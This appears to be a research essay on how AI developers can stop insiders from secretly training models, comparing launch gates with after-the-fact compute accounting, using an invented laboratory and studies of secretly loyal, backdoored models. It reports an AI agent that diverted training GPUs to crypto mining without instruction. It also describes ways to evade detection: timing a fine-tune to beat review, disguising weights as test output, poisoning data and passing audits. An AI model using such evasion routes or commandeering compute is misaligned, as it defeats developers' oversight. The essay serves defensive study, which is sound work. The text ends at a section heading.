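# Controlling insider AI training runs: refusing jobs at launch or finding them afterwards in compute records

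## Background: training jobs, insiders and two kinds of control

Controls on insider training runs are measures an AI developer takes to keep its own people, from new engineers to the chief executive, from using company chips to train a model for private ends. The concern is that someone who secretly trained a capable model to serve them, or who had sole use of one, might use it to take power over a company or a country. A developer can refuse unapproved jobs before they start, and it can record what every job used and check the records afterwards for unapproved work. How well either measure works depends on what a training job is, how much computing it takes, and who has the authority to start and stop it.

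### Jobs, schedulers and accelerator-hours

Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training runs on accelerators, chips designed for this kind of arithmetic (most are graphics processors, or GPUs). A developer keeps thousands of them in a cluster that many teams share. To use them, a researcher submits a job, which consists of a program, the data it should read and a request for a number of chips. A training job is a job whose program changes a model's weights. Pretraining builds a model from scratch on a huge body of text, while fine-tuning alters an existing model with far less data. Many other jobs only test a model or prepare data.

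A scheduler is software that allocates chips to researchers' jobs. It queues submitted jobs, finds free chips that match each request, starts the program and frees the chips when the program ends. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), a study of four clusters, describes a scheduler as necessary for managing resources and reports that jobs varied widely in type and purpose.

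*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, analyses six months of jobs from 2023 on two clusters, Seren and Kalos, with 4,704 GPUs between them. The schedulers, built on Slurm and Kubernetes, reserved a quota of GPUs for large pretraining jobs and let "best-effort" jobs use any that were idle. For each job, the scheduler's database recorded the submission, start and end times, the resources requested, the working directory, and whether the job completed, failed or was cancelled. Separate monitors sampled the hardware every 15 seconds. None of the fields named in the paper gives a job's purpose, which is a significant limitation for anyone trying to find malicious jobs in such records.

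The usual unit of use is the accelerator-hour, one chip in use for one hour, so that 8 chips held for 6 hours come to 48 accelerator-hours. To compare training runs across different chips, engineers convert this into floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication:

FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 seconds × useful operations per chip per second

The word "useful" is needed because chips in real work run below their advertised peak speed, and because an accelerator-hour measures how long a job held a chip, not what the chip did. In *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, one coding test spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data and another 19.0% checking the programs the model wrote, so the chips ran the model for only about half the time the job held them.

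### The example laboratory

All worked examples from here on use one invented developer, the example laboratory. It has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its staff submit 20,000 jobs a day. These figures are not taken from any real company.

| Example laboratory (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
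| FLOP in one accelerator-hour | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ |
| Accelerator-hours in a day, all chips busy | 2.4 million |
| FLOP in a day, all chips busy | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Jobs in a day | 20,000 |
| Average accelerator-hours per job | 120 |

A job that used a tenth of these chips for ten days would take 2.4 million accelerator-hours, as much as the whole cluster supplies in a day. The 48 accelerator-hours in the earlier example are about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of a day's supply.

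The invented figure of 20,000 jobs a day is towards the low end for a laboratory of this size. At the rate per chip recorded on Kalos, the laboratory would see about 14,000 jobs a day. At the rate on Seren, where people ran many more small jobs, it would see about 245,000. A cluster at Alibaba in 2020 handled some 20,000 a day with only 6,742 GPUs. A real developer of this size might therefore have ten times as many jobs to check as the invented laboratory.

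Job sizes vary enormously around the average of 120 accelerator-hours. On Kalos, pretraining made up 3.2% of the GPU jobs and used 94.0% of the GPU time, while evaluation, the testing of models, made up 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the time. With those proportions, the example laboratory would run about 640 pretraining jobs a day at some 3,500 accelerator-hours each, 18,600 evaluation jobs at about one accelerator-hour each, and some 780 other jobs averaging 160. An unapproved fine-tune of 48 accelerator-hours would not stand out in that last group. The proportions date from 2023 and come from a single cluster, so they are a better guide to the general pattern than to exact numbers. Still, a developer that watched only the few hundred largest jobs would cover nearly all of its computing but only a tiny share of its jobs.

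### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the developer's systems, including its leaders. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists four groups that might corrupt a model: insiders, nation-states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. In practice the groups overlap. A foreign intelligence service may place an agent on the staff, making that agent an insider. The service may also steal an engineer's password, as in the paper's opening scenario, and the scheduler will then treat the thief's jobs as the engineer's. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends the term to AI models that pursue goals their organisation did not intend, but "insider" below means a person.

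*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 500 to 2,000 for the number of people at the leading companies with access to training infrastructure. Its main concern is a far smaller group, the senior executives and technical leads. They have direct access to the infrastructure, can bypass monitoring, and will be among the last to lose their positions once AI systems do most AI research. These insiders are hard for any system of controls to handle, because the people who would normally investigate a suspicious training job report to the person who ordered it.

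### How a training run could serve a seizure of power

The most developed account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assume AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and describe three ways a handful of people could use such systems to take over a state.

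One route is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to institutional leaders. Even a dictator today relies on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or talk to the press. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed one person, that restraint would disappear. Forethought gives an example of how this might happen without a plot. A company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and follow every legal instruction. Some staff also want ethical limits, but management persuades everyone that these would reduce productivity. The finished system will then help with unethical but lawful tasks, which could include planting hidden loyalties in its successor.

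Those hidden loyalties create a second route. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model roughly as one that advances the interests of a particular person or group, its principal, without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. The principal could corrupt a military system indirectly. For example, a chief executive could have the company's internal AI systems made secretly loyal, and these could pass the loyalty on to each new generation of models until one with that loyalty was used in an army's drones.

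The remaining route is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few people use AI systems much stronger than anyone else's for weapons design, hacking or political strategy, without anyone needing to deploy AI in the army or civil service. Forethought expects executives to be well placed for this because they can demand unrestricted models and steer computing power towards their own projects.

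A private training run is of little use for the route through openly loyal workforces, since leaders would pursue it through official decisions about what to build and where to deploy it. It is more useful for the other two routes. Giving a model a secret loyalty means training it without colleagues noticing. Exclusive access may also need a run, either to build a stronger model than the company admits to having or to remove the guardrails from an existing one. Companies already use models without guardrails internally. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, from July 2026, describes evaluation staff working with "helpful-only" variants that lack the restrictions on public releases. An insider who can reach one of these does not need to train anything, so a control on training jobs will not stop them. If such models are locked away,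 fine-tuning is the obvious alternative. Forethought acknowledges that this is hard to control, noting that almost any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks its original rules and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time in ordinary research.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from unaltered ones at realistic levels of access. Asking a model outright never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. This is good evidence that narrow loyalties are easy to install and hard to find. It is much weaker evidence for the broader kind that could help topple a government, in which a model judges for itself when and how to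 help its principal. The agenda lists the feasibility of this broader kind as an open question.

Inserting a secret loyalty is also difficult in practice. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a loyalty inserted nine months into a year of training must survive the three months of legitimate training that follow, so the attacker must either make it resistant to change or insert it near the end. It argues that this is too hard for a lone researcher without substantial help from AI, and predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems can do the research themselves. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. Designing a covert training procedure is much harder than writing code to order, but the AI help available to a lone insider is clearly growing.

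### No known case

As of October 2026 no case has come to public light of a person inside an AI developer using a training run to gain power. The incidents that come nearest each lack an essential part:

- In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of its own origin, as *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts, and there is no public evidence of a run meant to produce it.
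- An experimental AI agent called ROME diverted training GPUs to mining cryptocurrency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. No person had told it to. The developers learned of it when a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged the traffic.
- Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories that later entered the training data of the model DeepSeek R1 and let users get past its safety guardrails. He worked from outside the company.

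The absence of known cases is weak evidence about the risk, because the systems that would make such a plot worthwhile did not exist until recently, if they exist now, and a successful secret loyalty would go unreported. But it leaves no record of attempts from which to estimate how often insiders try or how often controls catch them, so anyone choosing between controls has to reason from how the controls work and from related fields.

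### Preventive and detective controls

Auditors and security engineers distinguish controls by when they act. A preventive control blocks an unwanted act before it happens, while a detective control finds the act once it has begun or finished, so that someone can respond. A shop can use both. Its till will not pay out a refund until a manager turns a key, a preventive control that can delay an honest customer while the manager is at lunch. At closing time, a clerk counts the cash and compares it with the till's record. This detective control delays no customers, but the money may be gone by the time the clerk finds a shortfall.

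For training runs, the equivalent of the manager's key is a launch gate, which checks each job at submission and refuses to start it without the required approval. (Google already checks software before it runs on the company's own machines.) In compute accounting, which corresponds to the count at closing, the developer records what each job used and later checks it against what people approved. Reconciliation is the step that matches recorded use to approvals and lists whatever does not match. The scheduler is the natural place for a launch gate because jobs normally pass through it to reach the chips, and its log is the natural starting point for the accounts. An insider who can start a program on a machine without the scheduler bypasses the gate and leaves no entry in that log, which is a reason to draw the accounts partly from hardware monitors.

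Writers on secret loyalties recommend both kinds of control without always separating them. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post of October 2025, calls for several people to authorise critical updates, which is a preventive control, and for logs that nobody can alter, which help with detection. According to the post, both need engineering effort more than new research and will probably cost some productivity. Banerjee and Aarne put tamper-proof logs under infrastructure security, the part of their scheme that prevents attacks, but a log prevents an attack only if fear of discovery deters the insider. Forethought suggests a graded approach in which ambiguous work could either go ahead and be reviewed later or wait for several people to sign off, with stricter treatment for projects that use a lot of computing. That makes sense for someone secretly building a powerful new model, but it does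 much less about a fine-tune of 48 accelerator-hours.

Neither control is much use without someone who can act on its result. When a launch gate refuses a job, someone must be able to uphold the refusal even if a senior colleague wants it lifted. When reconciliation finds an unapproved job, someone must be able to cancel it if it is still running and seize what it has produced. Cancelling the job may not be enough, because large training jobs frequently save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, so that they can restart after a hardware failure. A run stopped halfway has already left usable weights in storage, and whoever responds has to lock those files before the insider copies them.

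## Working out how much time there is to stop each kind of run

Locking a job's checkpoints helps only if someone does it before the insider uses or copies the model. The time available depends on the run. Building a new model in secret takes weeks, which gives colleagues many chances to notice, but altering an existing model can take only an afternoon.

### The timing test

A control that acts after a job has started works only if

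detection lag + response time < time to harm

Detection lag is the time from the start of an unapproved job to the moment a person knows of it. Response time runs from that moment until someone has stopped the job and locked every file it produced. Time to harm runs from the start of the job to the first harmful use, copying or deployment of the model. Compute accounting finds jobs only after they start, so for every unapproved job, detection lag plus response time must be shorter than time to harm. A launch gate that refuses a job doesn't face this limit because the job never starts.

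An alert ends the detection lag only if someone reads it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week and that staff read about 50 of them. Those flags cover agents' behaviour rather than training jobs, and software filters them before people look. But a developer that handled suspect training jobs the same way would learn about few of those jobs.

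Time to harm includes the gap between finished weights and their first use, since stored weights do nothing until someone runs them. For a secret loyalty this gap can be long. *Secretly loyal AIs* identifies getting the altered model into use as the attacker's main bottleneck. Altering a private copy may be easy, but the copy achieves little until it becomes the model that everyone in the company uses. The insider would have to tamper with guarded systems or persuade colleagues to adopt the altered version, and the post's guess is that persuasion is easier. This could take weeks, during which colleagues could still find the run and delete its output. Colleagues should count only the time until the model's first use inside the company, not until its public release, because developers deploy their most capable systems internally first, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

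An insider who copies a model's weights can cut the time between the end of a job and the start of harm to minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take 27 minutes, and copying a model of 32 billion parameters would take under a minute. Once a copy is out of reach, deleting the original achieves nothing. Copying is most useful to an insider who wants exclusive use of a capable model and has other machines to run it on. It is much less useful to an insider who trains a secret loyalty into a model, because that plan needs other people to use the model. A developer can preserve the time to respond with an output hold, a rule that nobody may copy or deploy a job's weights until the developer has reconciled the job. Without one, it is prudent to assume that harm can begin when the job ends.

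### How big published runs are

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, but several reports from 2026 give enough detail to judge what an insider would need. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose base version the company pretrained from scratch on about 8,000 GPUs, using 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words). From that report, Lockwood infers in *MAI-1*, a page of notes on the model, that pretraining took about 510 hours (21 days), of which 459 were productive, for a total of about 3.76 million productive GPU-hours. The model uses only 35 billion of its trillion parameters per token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.6 × 10¹⁴ per GPU per productive second. The example laboratory's invented figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ is therefore realistic.

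Smaller developers use far less compute. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 23 days of pretraining on at most 512 GPUs, and a cost of about €500,000 for the whole project. The GPUs were A100s, an old type, and ran at about 21% of their peak speed. A thousand chips at the example laboratory could do the same arithmetic in about a day and a half. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 2,048 newer GPUs, equal to 2% of the example laboratory's chips.

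Fine-tuning takes even less compute, though the amount varies widely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours used for one released model, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and a run of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. At the low end, Willison (2026) cites a result from nanochat, an open-source training project, in which eight GPUs trained a small model from scratch in about three hours for about $73. The model beat the benchmark score of GPT-2, a 2019 model that had cost OpenAI about $43,000.

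| Run | Chip-hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| MAI base model, pretraining (Lockwood's inference) | 3,760,000 | 21 days |
| Covert run on 1% of the example laboratory | 720,000 | 30 days |
| *EngGPT2*, pretraining | 235,000 | 23 days |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, supervised fine-tuning | 17,205 | not given |
| *EngGPT2*, all fine-tuning | 4,000 | 10 days |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, one reinforcement-learning run | 763 | not given |
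| Covert fine-tune at the example laboratory | 48 | 6 hours |
| nanochat, from scratch | 24 | 3 hours |

The chips differ between rows, so their hours are not directly comparable. All of EngGPT2's fine-tuning took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the example laboratory could supply in 250 accelerator-hours, or about 31 hours on eight chips.

These sizes may also be shrinking. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims to match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. It puts the cost at around $0.5 million and the computing at about half of what GPT-3 needed in 2020, which would be some 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Magic is describing its own product, and no outside check accompanies the claim. But even a much smaller gain would matter here, because an insider at a leading developer presumably knows that developer's best methods.

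### Five kinds of run

A covert large run is an unapproved job that uses a substantial share of the cluster for days or weeks. A small covert fine-tune alters an existing model in hours, using a few chips. A tampered approved run is a properly approved job whose data or code an insider has altered. In a diverted allocation, someone receives chips for one purpose and uses them for another. A leader-approved run is a harmful run that the people who control approvals have authorised.

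| Kind of run | Size at the example laboratory | Duration | When harm begins | Can anyone undo it before then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert large run | 1,000 chips, 720,000 accelerator-hours | 30 days | When the insider uses or copies the model or a good enough checkpoint | Yes, by cancelling the job and locking its checkpoints |
| Small covert fine-tune | 8 chips, 48 accelerator-hours | 6 hours | Possibly minutes after the job ends | Only within hours, unless the plan needs colleagues to adopt the model |
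| Tampered approved run | No extra use | As long as the approved job | At the first deployment, usually internal | Yes, by retraining from clean data, if anyone finds the change |
| Diverted allocation | Up to the whole grant, for example 500 chips | Up to the length of the grant, for example 14 days | As for a covert run of the same size | Yes, if anyone sees what the chips are doing |
| Leader-approved run | Up to the whole cluster | Hours to weeks | When the leaders first use the model | Only if someone can overrule them |

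### Covert large runs

One percent of the example laboratory's chips for 30 days gives

1,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 720,000 accelerator-hours

720,000 × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose the laboratory reconciles its records every night and a person reads the results on working days. If a job starts on Friday evening, that person sees it on Monday and may need another day to find its owner, cancel it and lock the checkpoints. The total is about four days against thirty, so the test passes easily.

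The margin is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, an insider who takes a tenth of the cluster, 10,000 chips, can finish the same computation in three days, before the Monday review. That would lengthen everybody else's queue, so colleagues might complain sooner. Second, the checkpoints saved before a run is stopped may already be useful. After four days on 1,000 chips, the run has used 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, only a little less than Magic says it needed to match a leading open model.

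But an insider gains nothing by matching a model that anyone can download. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a sixth the size of Microsoft's, and the insider's employer probably has a better model already. The insider would do better to start from the employer's best weights and train them further for a particular purpose. The 720,000 accelerator-hours are about 42 times what *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* records for supervised fine-tuning. Further training can be a large job, though. According to Lockwood, the biggest reinforcement-learning job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,864 GPUs. If the insider starts from the employer's weights, every checkpoint is at least roughly as capable as the original model, and some early ones may already be good enough to use. Thirty days is then an upper limit on the time to harm, not counting any delay before deployment, and the review schedule should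 assume a much shorter time.

The legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is too high to use as an internal alarm level. Several laws on advanced AI, including California's, apply to models that took more than this amount of compute to train. A run of that size would take 29 days on all the chips at the example laboratory, or nearly eight years on one percent of them. A covert run would therefore never set off an alarm at that level, and if a run did reach it, everyone in the company would already have noticed that their own jobs had stopped. The laws use the threshold to decide which models and developers owe duties to the public.

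### Small covert fine-tunes

A fine-tune of 48 accelerator-hours is one fifteen-thousandth the size of the large run. At the €2 per GPU-hour that *EngGPT2* assumes, it would cost less than €100. Some alterations could cost even less. *Secretly loyal AIs* estimates that a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a trigger word, would cost about $30 through a commercial fine-tuning service. It assumes that a sophisticated loyalty would cost at least a hundred times as much. That multiple is a guess, but even $3,000 is a tiny fraction of a large developer's spending.

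The same nightly reconciliation fails if an insider starts a job at six in the evening, it ends at midnight, and the copy is complete by 12:30. A reviewer who reads the list at nine the next morning and needs an hour to act would finish 16 hours after the job started, but the copy is complete after six and a half. To act in time, the laboratory would have to match records at least every few hours and keep someone on call all night with the authority to lock files. The reviewer would still have to pick out this job from the hundreds of ordinary jobs a day that are at least as large.

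A developer has much more time if the insider wants to plant a secret loyalty, because the altered weights must then get into the company's main model. That adds days or weeks to the time to harm, so a review the next morning is soon enough. The same 48-accelerator-hour run can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to stop in time, depending on what the insider wants the model for. The developer cannot tell this from the scheduler's records, so it has to plan for the faster case or make the weights difficult to copy.

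### Runs hidden inside approved work

An approved run that an insider has tampered with usually leaves the most time to act but the fewest signs. Harm begins when the company deploys the model, often weeks after training starts. But the job has an approval, uses the chips requested for it and ends on schedule, so a control that checks only approvals and chip-hours would never detect the tampering. The preparation may not appear in the records either. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that an attacker could use GPUs outside the developer's systems to optimise the data that will go into the approved run.

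A small amount of altered data can be enough to backdoor a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though these backdoors were simple triggers, far from a loyalty that adapts to circumstances. Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about fine-tuning data, which mostly comes from private sources. An insider can study the filters before writing anything, and they suspect that companies vet this data less carefully, expecting attackers to come through the public internet. Fine-tuning also comes late, so an insider who waits for it leaves less time before deployment. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that developers keep training their models after release, which gives an insider more opportunities but may also erode an existing loyalty.

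Damage is much harder to undo after deployment than before it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack with stolen passwords in which a company discovers, nine months late, that its coding model has been inserting security flaws. By then every system updated with the model's help is suspect, and engineers have to rewrite years of work. An insider's tampering would cause the same problem.

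A diverted allocation differs in that the chips do unauthorised work, which leaves evidence beyond the usage totals. The totals can still be in order. A team with 500 chips for two weeks of testing has 168,000 accelerator-hours, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and could run a sizeable training job without exceeding its grant. Small diversions are even harder to detect. A covert fine-tune of 48 accelerator-hours would be 0.3% of the 17,205 GPU-hours that *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* gives for supervised fine-tuning. The paper's list also leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries, which could easily take more than 48 hours. A diverted run takes as long as a covert run of the same size, but it will take longer to detect, because comparing what people approved with what the chips did is harder than checking whether an approval exists.

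### Leader-approved runs

Leaders with the whole cluster at their disposal could complete the 10²⁴ FLOP of the covert large run in a little over seven hours, but they would have little need to hurry. Pistillo and colleagues found that chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policies, and safety and security committees still make consequential decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a costly pretraining run. A leader's run therefore has a valid approval by definition, and reconciliation will find no discrepancy.

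For this kind of run the response time matters more than the lag. Dozens of engineers may know about the job from the first day and believe that it has a legitimate purpose. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can bypass monitoring, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might expose them. So even an engineer who understands what is happening has to persuade someone with the power to stop the run, such as a board member or a regulator, before the leaders start using the model. Nobody has published a measurement of how long that takes. It would probably take weeks, and it might never happen. The committees could help, since a run that several people must approve can go ahead only if all of them are complicit or deceived.

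### Examining the model afterwards

Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) is the best available evidence on whether a developer that misses a run at the time could still find the problem by testing the finished model. They altered Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, that would favour one politician. The models were meant to do this only with users who already held extreme views of the right kind, and otherwise to behave as ordinary assistants. In new test conversations, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the cases where it was meant to, at all three sizes, and in at most 2.5% of similar cases where the user was not extreme.

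The five audit methods that used only prompting never worked until the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and even that helped only a little. Direct questions then exposed the 7-billion-parameter model in 17% of answers, but the rate across all five methods was 3% to 6%, depending on the model. An automated auditing agent did no better until it knew both the politician and the conditions. Even then the results were hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before any tampering and 40% after it.

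Inspecting the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models of 7 billion parameters on mixtures of poisoned and ordinary conversations, with the poisoned ones making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appeared where intended | Audits that knew the politician and found the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
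|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 1 of 150 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1 of 150 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 150 | 1 of 3 |

Random samples of a hundred conversations from these mixtures would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to a third or a half of the poisoned conversations. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in every sample. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is a little optimistic, since clean data of the same type would probably also produce about two flags per hundred. But a person can read seven conversations in a few minutes, and these poisoned ones were in plain language.

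The result may understate what auditors could do. The audits were small, and nobody examined the models' internal workings, a method that has caught simpler backdoors in earlier research. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also argues that auditors could test for each plausible beneficiary of a secret loyalty in turn, since there are perhaps 25 of them, or at most 2,000 counting every insider. But the table shows that auditors who already had the right name almost never exposed the models with diluted poison, so going through 25 names would mostly fail too.

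However, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* warns that an attacker who knows the audits can keep adjusting a model until it passes them. Data inspection can also fail. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

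A developer that misses a run while it is happening should therefore not count on catching it later by testing the model. Its best chance is to examine the training data, but in a covert fine-tune the insider chooses that data and can delete it when the job ends. Unless the developer's systems keep a copy of what each job read, somewhere the insider cannot reach, the kind of evidence that Lamerton and Roger's monitor relied on will be gone by the time anyone looks.

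## Refusing unapproved jobs at launch

A launch gate removes the need to detect a job before it does harm, but only for the jobs it refuses. Deciding which jobs to refuse is hard because the gate has little information beyond the approvals on file and what the submitter declares.

### What happens when someone submits a job

Suppose an engineer at the example laboratory wants to fine-tune a model on 8 chips for 6 hours. With a gate in the scheduler, the request goes through four steps:

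1. The engineer submits the program with a list of the data and weights it will read, the number of chips, a time limit, a declared purpose and the reference number of an approval.
2. The gate identifies the engineer from the login, and the program from its hash, a short string computed from the code that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The gate looks up the approval and checks that it is still valid, names this engineer, and covers the declared purpose, the weights and the accelerator-hours.
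4. If everything matches, the job starts and receives credentials that open the files on its list. If the request is of a kind that needs a person's judgement, it waits in a queue and an approver gets a message. Otherwise the gate refuses the job and logs who asked for what and which check failed.

The software's part of this takes seconds, but a person's decision takes hours or days, since an approver has to read the request, may need to ask the engineer about it, and may be asleep when it arrives. The example laboratory receives 20,000 jobs a day, or one every 4.3 seconds, so people cannot decide on each job. They have to approve each project or training run once, in advance, and the software then compares each job with that approval.

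The scheduler can enforce a job's declared size because it allocates the chips and can end the job at its time limit. The declared purpose is harder to enforce, because an engineer can call a fine-tune an evaluation and the gate cannot detect this from the label. Limiting the job's credentials helps a little. An evaluation reads weights and writes test scores, so the gate can withhold permission to save model-sized files from any job submitted as an evaluation. A determined engineer might still save the altered weights in small pieces that look like test results.

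### Google's gate for production software

The best-documented gate of this kind protects user data, not model weights. Google runs its services on Borg, a system that starts and manages programs across its data centres. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), a check that Google described publicly in 2019, determines which programs Borg may start. It is meant to limit the risk from insiders, a term Google uses for both employees who misuse their access and outsiders who have stolen an employee's account.

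Much of the checking happens before launch. According to Google's technical description, last updated in May 2024, most of the company's source code sits in one central repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. A build system that employees cannot tamper with turns the code into a program and signs a certificate listing the sources used. Changing the program afterwards invalidates the signature. Settings supplied at launch go through the same review as code. Each service also has a policy that defines which code may run under its identity, and changes to that policy require review too.

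At launch, Borg's central controller consults BAB before it grants the job a cryptographic certificate, which the job needs to prove its identity to Google's other systems, including those that hold user data. On a training cluster, tying the check to the certificate would also restrict engineers who start programs without the scheduler. If the storage system opened the company's weights only to jobs with a certificate, these engineers could use the chips but couldn't load the company's weights to fine-tune them.

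BAB runs this check even when the person submitting the job has authority to run the service, so no employee acting alone should be able to use unreviewed code to access user data. Google's 2019 announcement calls this a move from trusting an identity, and anyone who can use it, to trusting specific reviewed code. A thief with an engineer's password could submit jobs as that engineer but could not run code that nobody else had approved. Two colluding employees could still approve each other's code, and a reviewer in a hurry might pass something harmful. Google does not say how many insider attempts BAB has stopped, so the case for the design rests on how it works.

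During an outage, engineers may not have time for a review, so a Google developer can start a job with an emergency flag that overrides the check. The developer must submit a justification. BAB then logs the job, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Because the override lets a developer act alone, Google relies on other people finding out at once.

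BAB also rechecks jobs after they start. At least once a day, it compares the jobs Borg has started with the current policies, which catches jobs running under outdated policies and jobs that began with an override. It then notifies the service's owners of any mismatch. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but on a training cluster the owner of a suspect job may well be the insider, so the notice should also go to someone else. A daily recheck is also too slow to catch a small fine-tune in time.

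Google applies fewer controls to quality-assurance and development jobs that cannot reach sensitive data, and in rare cases a service can obtain an exception that turns BAB off. How strict the check is depends on what a job can reach, not on how many machines it uses.

### Starting in monitoring mode

*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) describes how the company introduced the check in dry-run mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked without blocking it. This let Google start small without disrupting its services, and it exposed existing problems such as outdated software. But the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects from the start, after briefly monitoring to check that the rules are correct. It also tries to write each policy for a whole part of the organisation, so that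 new projects fall under it automatically.

Lees and Chuvakin still advise other organisations to begin in dry-run mode, which may look inconsistent with Google's own experience. I think the two approaches fit different situations. An organisation with years of existing projects will have many that break any new rule, and enforcing it overnight would stop legitimate work. A new project has no existing violations to fix. The example laboratory could monitor its existing teams for a few weeks, add any missing approvals, and then enforce the rule. It could enforce the rule on every new cluster from the first day.

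In dry-run mode the gate is only a detective control, because every job still starts. If the laboratory never sets a date for enforcement, the gate will keep listing suspicious jobs for someone to review, and an insider's job will run during the review.

The automatic checks should be able to handle the number of jobs. According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google launches more than 4 billion containers (programs packaged with what they need to run) a week, or about 6,600 a second. Not all of them necessarily go through the strictest checks, but the example laboratory has to check fewer than one job every four seconds.

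### Why research code is an exception

Google acknowledges that human review before launch does not suit everything, and its first example is the iterative development of machine-learning code. In such cases it uses "alternative controls that compensate for human review", which it does not describe. This is a large gap for an AI developer that wants to copy BAB, because an insider would hide a fine-tuning run among the work that Google exempts from human review.

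The exemption lets researchers change a few lines, run the program, look at the result and try again without waiting for approval. In *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, the median job on both Shanghai clusters lasted two minutes. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) analyses a newer trace that Alibaba released in 2026, in which the median declared duration is about 25 minutes and the mean is 5.15 hours. If a colleague had to read the code before each of these jobs, most researchers would spend far longer waiting than computing.

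A launch gate for research therefore has to approve things that change more slowly than code, such as a person's membership of a project, the weights that project may use and its budget of accelerator-hours. Once approved, a researcher can run any code within those limits, so the gate does little to stop them from diverting the project's compute to other training runs.

Large pretraining runs are different because there are few of them, and a team settles most of the code before using weeks of cluster time. A developer could require BAB-style full review for them, which would make it hard for one insider to alter the approved code. BAB reviews code and settings but not training data, so the reviewed settings would also have to include a hash of every dataset. The job would then fail if anyone swapped a file after the review. This would catch changes made after approval, but not harmful data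 that was already there.

### Which jobs need a person

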